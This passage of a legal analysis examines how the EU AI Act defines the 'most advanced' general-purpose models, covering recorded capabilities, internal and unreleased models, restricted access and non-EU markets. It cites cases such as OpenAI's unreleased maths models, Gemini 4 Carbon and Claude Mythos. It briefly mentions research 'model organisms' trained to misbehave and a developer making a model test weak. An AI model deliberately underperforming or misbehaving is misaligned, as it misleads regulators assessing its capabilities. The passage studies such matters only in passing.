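The test setup can have the same effect. Epoch AI's software upgrade for SWE-bench Verified, for instance, changed the record and not the models.

Article 3(64) counts only recorded capabilities for the reference set, but it does not require anyone to have recorded the capabilities of the model being classified. Suppose a reference model has a recorded result of 60% on a maths benchmark, but would reach 75% with a better prompt that nobody has tried. A new model gets 65%. The new model falls short under the British wording, because the reference model is capable of 75%, but it qualifies under the EU wording, because the reference model's recorded result is only 60%.

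Undiscovered abilities in the most advanced models therefore can't raise the threshold, but a new model's undiscovered abilities still count as its capabilities, so its provider can't escape classification just by not testing. This difference matters less in practice, because under Article 51(1)(a) somebody has to evaluate the new model with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" before anyone can show that it has high-impact capabilities.

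This arrangement is sensible because nobody can compare a model with abilities that nobody knows about. A legal test based on "present" capabilities would have been close to useless, since a developer could always claim that the leading models were secretly much better than their results. The drawback is that the threshold can change suddenly even when neither model has changed. If someone finds the better prompt in the example and reruns the test, the reference model's result goes from 60% to 75%, and the new model no longer qualifies.

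### Four ways to read the word

On the *measured reading*, a capability counts as recorded once anyone, such as the developer, a university or a testing company, has measured it and kept the result. Similarly, the highest temperature recorded in a city is the highest that somebody measured there, whether or not a newspaper printed it. The Act also uses the word this way in Article 12, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. Companies keep these logs but have no duty to publish them.

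The *published reading* includes only public results. Its great advantage is that every provider can apply it, because a company can't compare its model with results it has never seen.

But the legislators called for publication explicitly elsewhere in the Act. In Hannes Snellman's copy of Chapter V, Article 53 requires providers to make a summary of their training content "publicly available", and under Article 52 the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Article 3(64) uses neither expression. Reading "recorded" as "published" would also give leading developers some control over the threshold, since they could choose which of their results to release.

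"Recorded" could also mean recorded in the documentation the Act requires, which we can call the *documented reading*. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", and to give it to the AI Office on request. This documentation is at least official, and the provider is responsible for its accuracy.

This reading has serious practical problems, however:

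- The duty to keep the documentation only started in August 2025, so at first there might have been no recorded capabilities at all.
- Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. If an open model matched the best models but used less than 10^25 FLOP, its provider might keep no such file, and whether it has to depends on the very definition one is trying to apply.
- The documentation is confidential, so other providers could not use it to assess their own models.

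The drafting history also counts against this reading. The draft of 6 December 2023 already contained both the definition and the duty to document evaluation results, but the drafters did not link them.

Finally, on the *use reading*, a capability counts once a model has shown it in real work. The Spanish version comes closest to this. Recital 111 also gives it some support, noting that people could understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release or "when deployers interact with the model". (Deployers are the organisations that use an AI system.) Some abilities also show up in use before any benchmark covers them. For example, when a developer publishes a mathematical proof found by an unreleased model, the proof is good evidence of ability even though it is not a test score.

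Results from use are hard to compare across models. If a customer reports that a model found a serious software flaw, the customer may have given it special tools, helped it along, or tried a hundred times. A fair comparison would require giving another model the same tools and the same number of attempts, which amounts to running a test. Recital 111 is about understanding capabilities better over time, and it also calls for "benchmarks and indicators for model capability". That is a good reason to update the record after release, but it only weakly supports accepting anecdotes as the record.

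Vals AI has published a GPQA Diamond result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Suppose Google also has a MATH-level-5 result for the model in its own files, and a customer has found a use for the model that nobody has tested.

| Evidence | Measured reading | Published reading | Documented reading | Use reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's GPQA Diamond result | counts | counts | counts only if Google put it in the documentation | does not count |
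| Google's own MATH-level-5 result | counts | does not count | counts if Google put it in the documentation | does not count |
| The customer's discovery | counts once somebody tests it | counts once somebody tests it and publishes the result | counts once Google tests it and documents the result | counts |

Reading "recorded" as "measured" fits the text best. This reading works in all the language versions, matches the ordinary sense of the word, and is consistent with Article 51(1)(a), since benchmarks and similar tools produce measurements. If the Commission adds official benchmarks under Article 51(3), results on those benchmarks will in practice be the record that matters.

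The definition of "recorded" needs a minimum standard for test quality, or a botched test would count as much as a careful one. DeepSeek-R1's failed run on MMLU-Pro, for example, produced a record that didn't measure the model's capabilities. The word "appropriate" in Article 51(1)(a) seems to provide that standard.

When two careful tests disagree, the regulator should arguably use the higher result. A capable model can score low for many reasons, such as a poor prompt, a tight token limit or a developer who wants it to look weak. It is harder for a model to score high without the ability, although it can if it saw the answers in training, so the regulator would have to check for that. For GPT-4o, the regulator would use Epoch AI's result on GPQA-diamond, provided that it tests Qwen and the other models just as carefully.

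### A precedent from product liability

Under the measured reading, if private results count, a company could come under the extra duties, or fail to get out of them, because of a number it had no way of knowing. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a case about defective products, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (Case C-300/95, 1997).

Directive 85/374 made producers liable for harm from defective products even when they were not at fault. Under Article 7(e), a producer could escape liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In the British law that implemented this defence, the test was instead what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict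 liability into liability for negligence.

The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the law in a way that conflicted with the directive. But the Court did interpret the directive. It held that the test was the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than the industry's usual safety standards or what the particular producer actually knew. It added that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. Article 7(e) does not contain the word "accessible", but the Court considered the requirement implicit.

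The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it decides, had illustrated the point with two similar studies, as Mondaq's *Article 7(e) of the Product Liability Directive* recounts. An American university publishes one in an international English-language journal. An academic in Manchuria publishes the other in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European producer would be expected to know about the American study but not the Manchurian one.

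Much of this also applies to Article 3(64). Both rules refer to the most advanced level, not the average, so a provider could not defend itself by arguing that its model is ordinary for the industry. Not knowing about a rival's published results would not help it either. And if the Court was willing to add "accessible" to Article 7(e), it could add it to Article 3(64) as well. That would probably exclude results in another company's private files, which are even harder to find than the article in the Manchurian journal.

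Information can be accessible even if it is published somewhere obscure. Mondaq notes that digital search was at an early stage in 1997. A provider today can find a test report in Chinese and have it translated within minutes, so the Court's test would probably cover nearly everything on the open internet. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Liability for defective blood products* describes an English case in which the defence failed where a producer should have known of a defect through accessible information, even if it could not have avoided the defect. An AI provider would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that it had not checked the public leaderboards.

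In other respects the analogy is weak. The directive's test is whether somebody *could have discovered* a defect, while Article 3(64) depends on what somebody *has recorded*. Anyone with an account can test a released model, so its capabilities are accessible in the Court's sense, but they are not recorded until someone runs the test. The EU has since adopted a new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. One of its recitals keeps the test of the most advanced accessible knowledge. Parliament and the Council negotiated that directive at the same time as the AI Act, so they knew the word "accessible" but did not use it in Article 3(64).

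The accessibility requirement also has a different effect in the two laws. In a product liability case it protects the producer, since counting hidden knowledge would only make the defence harder. Under the AI Act, counting hidden results may help a provider rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. If the strongest models have done better in private tests than in public ones, including the private results raises the level a model must match. Leaving them out makes the rules more predictable, but it doesn't always make them more lenient.

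The biggest difference is who needs the access. A producer in 1985 had to find the relevant knowledge itself, and the defence exists to share the risk fairly between the producer and the person it harmed. Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first assessment, but the Commission can correct it later and can demand test results from any provider under its supervision. It may be fairest to judge the provider's assessment only by results it could have found, but let the Commission use private results when it designates a model. The provider would then have extra duties from the date of the decision, but would not have broken the law before then. Whether the Commission may rely on results it can't show to the provider is a separate question about confidential evidence.

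## Do internal and unreleased models count?

AI companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before they release it. Matteo Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. He also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If internal models belong to the reference set, providers have to compare their models with ones that nobody outside the developer can use.

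Whether the Act imposes duties on the developer of an unreleased model is a separate question from whether other models can be measured against that model. The answers can differ because a law can use something as a standard without regulating it. For example, the 1985 product liability directive measured producers against the most advanced scientific knowledge but put no duties on the scientists.

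### What the definition excludes

Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced "general-purpose AI models", and Article 3(63) defines that term. The definition excludes models used "for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased research model, however capable, is therefore not a general-purpose AI model under the Act and can't be one of the most advanced.

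This argument is hard to dispute, because the definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the Act. The definition also covers models "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which implies that someone places them there. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, also says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

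But the exclusion depends on how an unreleased model is used. If a developer's lawyers use the model to draft contracts and its support staff use it to answer customers, neither use is research, development or prototyping. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if engineers are still experimenting with the same model. Recital 97 suggests that it doesn't, because the recital excludes only models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". The word "sole" isn't in Article 3(63), but a court can use the recital to interpret the article, as the Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989).

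The phrase "used for research" is ambiguous too. It could mean that researchers are working on the model, or that they are using the model to do research. The first reading fits the rest of the phrase better, because "development" and "prototyping" are things a company does with an unfinished product. Under that reading, a developer loses the exclusion when it stops building the model and starts using it. The second reading is also normal English, and it would exclude a finished model used only for mathematics research.

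### The Commission's shorter version

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines weaken the argument from the definition, probably by accident. Three times, they quote Article 3(64) as referring to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", leaving out the words "general-purpose AI". The exclusion in Article 3(63) doesn't apply to this shortened phrase, because it limits the term "general-purpose AI model", not the word "model" alone.

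A provider could cite this as the Commission's reading, but the argument would be weak. Recital 111 has the full wording, as law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy shows. The introduction to the guidelines also refers to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* keeps the term in its paraphrase. The guidelines cover only general-purpose models, so the drafters probably shortened the phrase.

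The short version also leads to odd results if taken literally. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is one of the most advanced AI models of any kind, but nobody could sensibly determine whether a chatbot matches or exceeds its capabilities. The comparison in Article 3(64) only works between models that do roughly the same range of tasks.

### Pistillo's route from internal use to the market

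A better case for including internal models rests on the Act itself. It draws on arguments that Pistillo first made in a memorandum for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and revised in May 2026 as a chapter for a legal commentary. He asks whether the Act regulates internal models and doesn't discuss the reference set, so his arguments need some checking before anyone applies them to Article 3(64).

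His main obstacle is Article 2(1)(a), which sets out whom the Act applies to. It covers providers who place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose *models*, it mentions only placing on the market. So a company can come under the Act by starting to use its own system, but apparently not by starting to use its own model.

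Pistillo gets around this in five steps:

1. The models that developers use internally are usually general-purpose models, and often their most capable ones.
2. To get much work out of a model, a developer has to build it into a system, with access to things like files, code and computing power. Very little may be enough. Recital 97, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, gives a user interface as an example of what turns a model into a system.
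3. When the developer makes that system available to its own staff in the EU, it puts the system into service.
4. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
5. Article 2(1)(a) then covers the model.

If this is right, the exclusion in Article 3(63) ends at the same moment, because it only lasts until the model is on the market. A model that engineers only train and test would stay outside the Act. But Pistillo points out that developers usually build a model into a system before they release it, so few internal models would be excluded.

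Pistillo also considers a shorter argument. "Placing on the market" requires a commercial activity, which the Commission's *Blue Guide* to product law explains as supply in a business-related context. A company that uses a model to run its own business might fit that description. But "placing on the market" would then mean almost the same as "putting into service", and few people would say a tool that never leaves its maker is on the market. Pistillo shares these doubts and finds the five-step argument more persuasive.

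Finally, he argues that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still cover a company's narrow in-house tools, but not its most capable and potentially most dangerous models. He concedes that this might be less odd than it looks, since some commentators see the duties for models as a lighter version of those for systems.

### The exemption for internal processes

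The fourth step is the weak point, because recital 97 also contains an exemption. The duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the exemption in a footnote, but his five steps don't deal with it.

The Commission's guidelines use the same conditions in an example of placing on the market. A model counts as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites this example in support of the shorter route but leaves out the conditions. They make the Commission's position narrower than his, because only some internal use then counts as placing on the market.

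The guidelines don't explain when a process is "essential", so real cases can be hard to classify. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient. Google's cloud customers depend on those data centres, but would still have a service if the centres were slightly less efficient. A model that screens job applicants is easier to classify because it clearly affects people's rights. A model that only proves theorems for the company's own researchers probably meets neither condition.

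Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, describes the whole question as open, as does Pistillo's later chapter. Christoph Winter, general editor of the commentary that includes the chapter, says that many of the Act's most important provisions on general-purpose AI models have more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

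### The research exceptions

Even if internal use normally brings a model under the Act, Article 2(6) exempts any system or model developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

Pistillo considers this exception narrow. A model that a company trained for general use doesn't qualify just because some scientists now work with it. Recital 25 also treats "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until the resulting model or system goes on the market or into service. A company that uses one model to build a better one for sale would therefore have trouble relying on Article 2(6).

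The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year. Product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or in full production. He derives two tests from this distinction, scale and purpose.

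"Model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour in a controlled setting, pass both tests. So does a model that OpenAI trained with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 to understand its internal computations. A new training method that fixes weaknesses in current products would fail the purpose test.

Pistillo also sees problems with his own tests. A very large project can still be science, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and scale isn't part of the description of scientific research in the EU's data protection law. But if only purpose counts, research is hard to separate from product development, because a discovery that looks like pure science today may go into a product next year. According to the EU portal Interoperable Europe, stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on how the research exemptions work in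 practice.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, but only before a model or system goes on the market or into service. On Pistillo's reading, a developer can train and test a model without triggering the Act, but the exemption ends when the developer's staff start using the model for their work.

### One model from the first training run

The guidelines contain another possible argument for counting internal and unreleased models, which doesn't depend on recital 97. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general capabilities. It treats any later work the provider does on the model, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle and not as the creation of a new model.

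The Commission expects some providers to notify it before training ends, although Article 3(63)'s exclusion for models in development seems to cover a model still in training. The two are consistent if the guidelines are about models intended for the market. Pistillo similarly separates a provider's duties before it releases a model from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The lifecycle rule determines how far back a model's history goes. It already assumes that the model is a general-purpose AI model, so it can't bring a model that never reaches the market under that definition.

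Under this rule, an unreleased version of a model may still count if an earlier version has been released. Suppose a company releases a model, trains it for another three months and keeps the stronger version to itself. According to the guidelines, the two versions are the same model, which is already on the market, so the exclusion no longer applies. The private version's test results are then arguably capabilities "recorded in" a released model, and competitors' models would have to match the results of a version that customers can't use.

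The Commission probably didn't intend this. It adopted the rule because developers compress, merge and retrain models so often that it is hard to tell whether a changed model is still the same model. A broad concept of a model makes sense for documentation and risk assessment, which should continue as the model changes. For comparing capabilities, it would be better to attach each result to the version that achieved it, as Epoch AI already does when reporting its tests.

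### From scope to the reference set

The arguments about scope don't all work for the reference set, and one of them works in the opposite direction:

| Argument | Does the Act regulate the internal model? | Can the internal model be in the reference set? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(63) excludes research models before release | suggests no | suggests no, because Article 3(64) uses the defined term |
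| Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting models into service | suggests no | irrelevant, because it only determines who has duties |
| Recital 97 treats a model in the provider's own system as placed on the market | suggests yes | suggests yes, but less strongly |
| Recital 97 lifts the duties for purely internal processes | suggests no | unclear, because a model without duties may still be a general-purpose AI model |
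| Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt research | no, for some models | mostly irrelevant, because a law can use an exempt model as a yardstick |
| The Act would otherwise miss the most capable models | suggests yes | suggests no, because inclusion can free released models from duties |
| The lifecycle starts with pre-training | yes, if the model is on its way to the market | suggests yes, for private versions of a released model |

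Recital 97 is less convincing as evidence about the reference set because its conclusion concerns providers' obligations. Under the recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system, the obligations for models "should continue to apply" alongside those for systems. The purpose is to stop a provider from avoiding its duties by putting a model in a product. Nothing in the recital suggests that the legislators were considering which models others have to match.

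Still, it would be awkward to treat a model as placed on the market under one article but not another. If the Court of Justice accepted Pistillo's reading of recital 97, a provider would have a decent argument that the same model is a general-purpose AI model throughout the Act, including in Article 3(64).

### OpenAI's unreleased models

During 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from models that it had not released:

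- In May, one of its internal models disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.
- On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.
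- In papers dated 4 December, an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. The main result has a proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step (GeekRadar, December 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

In any ordinary sense, these models are among the most advanced in the world. Whether the December model belongs in the reference set depends on the reading:

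| Reading | When the December model counts |
|---|---|
| Strict reading of Article 3(63) | only after release |
| "Used for research" means research on the model | possibly now, if OpenAI has finished developing it |
| Pistillo's reading of recital 97 | now, if OpenAI has built it into a system that its staff in the EU use |
| The guidelines' example of internal processes | now, if OpenAI needs it to provide a product or service, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU |
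| The guidelines' lifecycle rule | now, if it comes from the same pre-training run as a released model |
| "The most advanced models", taken literally | now |

Several of these conditions have nothing to do with how capable the model is. On Pistillo's reading, for example, the bar for every other provider could change because OpenAI gave an employee in Europe access to a model. That access can reasonably affect whether OpenAI has duties, since EU law applies only where there is some connection with the EU, but it makes little sense as a test of which models are the most advanced.

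Article 2(6) probably wouldn't exempt a model like this, even if OpenAI says it uses the model only for mathematics, which is science. If OpenAI trained the model as a general-purpose one, it didn't develop the model specifically for scientific research, as the exemption requires. If it trained the model only for mathematics, the model may not be general enough to count as a general-purpose AI model.

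### Does a proof record general capabilities?

The proofs are public evidence of what an internal model can do. Anyone can read the published papers, and a computer can check many of the proofs. By contrast, a company can't compare its model with scores in OpenAI's private files.

The October batch even resembles a test. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) explains in *New Math from OpenAI*. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, a success rate of about 9%.

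However, nobody can fairly repeat this test. The solutions are public now, so a later model may have learned them in training. This can happen with benchmarks too, but it is unavoidable with open problems, because the achievement becomes known when the solution is published. A regulator could give other models the 3,600 or so remaining problems, but OpenAI's model failed to make progress on those, so that would be a different and harder test.

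A bigger problem is that all these results are in mathematics, while Article 3(64) refers to "the capabilities" of the most advanced models, not to their best one. Mathematics alone can settle little under the method of Hobbhahn and colleagues. In their formula, a perfect result on the maths benchmark adds 2.30 to the score, out of a possible 10.15 before the fixed deduction of 5.25. The other 7.85 comes from science questions, general knowledge and programming, and the proofs contain no results for any of these.

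Even the mathematical ability that makes the OpenAI models exceptional would barely raise their scores under the formula. The formula's maths benchmark consists of competition problems, on which the best models already scored about 98% by early 2026. A model that settles famous conjectures could score at most two percentage points higher on the benchmark, which would raise its overall score by less than 0.05.

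It is still reasonable to expect such a model to be good at other things, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. There are exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which ranks much higher in science than in software engineering. The proofs are good evidence that the models are among the best at mathematics, and a good reason to test them on other tasks. A regulator would still need those tests before using one of the models as a reference model.

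The Commission might not be able to run those tests. It can demand information and access from providers of general-purpose AI models, but it is doubtful that these powers cover an internal model if the Act doesn't apply to it. The Commission then couldn't test the reference model under the same conditions as other providers' models.

### What inclusion would do to released models

Including a very strong internal model in the reference set would never impose extra duties on another company's released model, because adding a stronger model either raises the bar or leaves it unchanged. If the bar rises, some released models would no longer have the extra duties.

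If internal models count and a model has to match the strongest member of the reference set, OpenAI could argue in a rebuttal that GPT-6 Astra, which it has released, isn't one of the most advanced because it falls far short of the internal model that disproved the Poincaré conjecture. A developer would then get lighter duties for the model it sells because it has kept a better one to itself. The legislators can't have wanted that, which is a strong reason to leave internal models out of the reference set, at least on the reading that requires a match with the strongest member.

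The Act could address the risks of powerful internal models without including them in the reference set. Suppose the set contains only released models, and an internal model outperforms all of them. If the Act covers that internal model, the model has high-impact capabilities, and its developer would have to assess and reduce the risks. For safety, the scope of the Act therefore matters more than the reference set. Pistillo could be right that the Act covers internal models even if the threshold for other models stays the same.

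Even then, the developer might object that its model poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that one of the most advanced models should be classified only if it also meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). That definition requires a risk that can spread at scale along the value chain, and a model without customers barely has a value chain. The objection is weaker if the developer uses the internal model to train its next product, because the model's flaws could pass to the product. Recital 110 mentions risks from models training other models.

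Leaving internal models out makes the bar lag behind what the best developers can do. METR's estimate suggests a typical lag of about two months, less than the six months that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose between updates of the reference model. Once a developer releases a model to the public, the model can enter the set with whatever results testers have recorded for that version. The lag is a serious problem only when a developer keeps a model internal for much longer, or supplies it to a few chosen customers and never to the public.

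## Do models with restricted access or outside the EU market count?

A developer that sells a model to a few chosen customers is no longer just researching or prototyping it, so the exclusion in Article 3(63) probably doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the model can belong to the reference set when the general public can't use it, or when nobody in the EU can.

The answer depends on how much access the definition requires. On the *worldwide reading*, any general-purpose model in commercial use can count among the most advanced, wherever its customers are. On the *Union-market reading*, only models placed on the EU market can count. The *general-availability reading* also requires that ordinary customers in the EU can get the model.

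### One customer can be enough

The definition of "making available" in Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of customers. It covers supply for use as well as for distribution, so it applies even if the customer has no right to pass the model on.

A private contract with a single customer in the EU, such as a bank in Frankfurt, would be enough to put a model on the market there. Two examples in the European Commission's guidelines involve only one customer. A model is on the market once its developer copies it onto a customer's own infrastructure in the EU, or supplies it to one company there that builds products on it.

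Outside testing may be an exception. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to product law, a manufacturer doesn't place a product on the market by handing over a pre-production unit for testing. A developer could argue the same about an unfinished model that it lends to outside evaluators. But calling a model a "preview" shouldn't be enough to qualify. A customer that uses the preview to find and fix flaws in its own software seems to be putting the model to ordinary use rather than testing it.

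The general-availability reading has little support in the text. The legislators put the number of users in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation. Under that annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it. Article 3(64) is about what a model can do, which doesn't depend on how many customers it has. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, expressly limits its comparison to widely deployed models.

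The best reason for the general-availability reading is practical, since competitors can't test a model they can't get. But they may not need to if an independent tester has published the model's results.

### A model sold only abroad

If an American developer sells a model to American hospitals and law firms but refuses every customer in the EU, it hasn't placed the model on the market in the Act's sense, because Article 3(9) refers to the Union market.

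But that doesn't exclude the model under Article 3(63), because the hospitals and law firms use it for their daily work, not for research, development or prototyping. So it is still a general-purpose AI model, and to belong to the reference set in Article 3(64) it only has to be among the most advanced.

Elsewhere in the Act, the legislators mentioned the Union when they wanted a territorial limit, as in the rules on scope, the definition of placing on the market and Annex XIII. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines also tie the examples of placing on the market to the Union. But those examples determine who has duties. The Commission can still measure other models against one whose developer has no link to the EU and therefore no duties.

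Article 3(65) doesn't put a territorial limit on the comparison, though it looks like a better argument for one. It requires a systemic risk to have "a significant impact on the Union market", which a model that nobody in the EU uses will rarely have. But this requirement applies to the model that the Commission is classifying, not to the models it compares that model with. A French chatbot that matches an American one has the same impact on the Union market whether or not Europeans can buy the American one. The guidelines also treat the comparison and the market impact separately. Their introduction describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, without mentioning territory, and then adds the impact on the Union market as a further element.

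The argument based on the Act's purpose is harder to dismiss. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to improve the functioning of the internal market, so one could argue that companies competing in that market should be compared with each other. On this view, a small provider in Lisbon shouldn't have to keep track of products available only in California or Shenzhen.

But suppose the leading American developers all left the EU. The best remaining model would become one of the most advanced on the Union-market reading, even if it were two years behind the best models elsewhere. Its provider could have extra duties just because its competitors had left. That seems wrong for a definition meant to identify unusually capable models. Article 51(3) also requires thresholds that reflect "the state of the art", which people don't normally take to differ between markets.

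The worldwide reading has the same problem as counting internal models. If a model has to match the strongest member of the set, a developer could sell its best model only in the United States and so get lighter duties for its second-best model, which it sells in the EU. Requiring a model to match only the weakest member mostly avoids this, so anyone who favours the worldwide reading should also favour the weakest-member reading.

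### Best available techniques

EU environmental law has an explicit rule for a similar question. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive (2010/75/EU), authorities set pollution limits for large industrial plants based on the "best available techniques". Article 3(10) defines these as the "most effective and advanced stage" in the development of an industrial activity.

A technique counts as available if the industry could use it at scale under economically and technically viable conditions. It must be "reasonably accessible to the operator", but nobody has to use or produce it "inside the Member State in question". A Polish cement plant can't dismiss a cleaner kiln just because only Austrian plants have one. As worded, the rule also covers a kiln that only Japanese plants have, although it refers to a single Member State, not the Union as a whole.

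The directive also has a separate category of "emerging techniques", which could outperform existing ones if developed commercially. It therefore distinguishes commercial techniques from experimental ones, rather than domestic from foreign. If Article 3(64) worked the same way, a model sold to a few customers abroad could count, but one that had never been used outside the laboratory could not.

"Accessible" would have to mean something different for AI models. A factory has to install the technique, so it must be able to buy it. An AI provider only needs the rival model's results to compare with its own, so a model unavailable to Europeans could count if its scores were public.

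The analogy shows that a standard in EU law can refer to the most advanced level regardless of where that level is reached, but it doesn't prove that Article 3(64) works this way. The legislators wrote the rule about location into the directive, so a court could read its absence from the AI Act as deliberate.

Counting foreign technology also has opposite effects under the two laws. Counting a cleaner foreign technique leads to stricter limits for factories, while counting a stronger foreign model can free AI providers from duties but never adds any. The environmental law's reason for counting foreign techniques therefore doesn't apply to the AI Act.

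### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and released it to a small group of cybersecurity teams (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). The same day, Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index with a score of 59, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

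Google planned to widen access through Fairwind, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a limited access programme for governments and trusted partners. According to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Fairwind has more than 650 partners. Applicants must pass a background check, and only their internal security teams may use the tools. Google did not announce a general release date or say whether Carbon would be available in the EU.

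Google made Carbon generally available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) describes the release as worldwide. Consumers need a subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

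For 13 days, most people couldn't use the model at the top of the index. Carbon could join the reference set immediately under the worldwide reading, but only on 10 November under the general-availability reading. Under the Union-market reading, the date depends on whether any of the first security teams was in the EU, which a competitor couldn't easily find out.

In this case, the answer made very little difference. Suppose the reference set was the top three models and models were compared by index score. If a model had to match the strongest of the three, leaving Carbon out would lower the threshold from 59 to 58. If it only had to match the weakest, the threshold would be 57 either way.

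### Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos models for much longer, because they are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It first let selected organisations try Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Anthropic later added 150 companies in 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. If even one of those companies used Mythos in the EU, the model was on the Union market. That seems likely with 15 countries involved, but it isn't certain from the number alone.

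EU institutions had to wait:

- In May 2026, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco and ask Anthropic to make Mythos available to the EU. That would probably need approval from the US government, according to a person quoted in the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.
- On 1 June, Bloomberg reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU agency to get access. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.
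- A US export order then shut down some versions of Mythos and left ENISA without access. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview, as Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported on 19 June.
- On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).
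- On 10 September, it confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, as The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported. A newer version, 5.1, stayed closed for the time being, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act, so ENISA's access didn't give the regulator any test results of its own. But Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers started in August 2026, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

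Regnier's statement makes most sense if the Commission believed Mythos was on the Union market or soon would be, because the AI Office's powers cover models that fall under the Act. But Regnier may only have wanted to pressure Anthropic. The Commission's statements about Mythos concern cybersecurity and access, not the meaning of Article 3(64).

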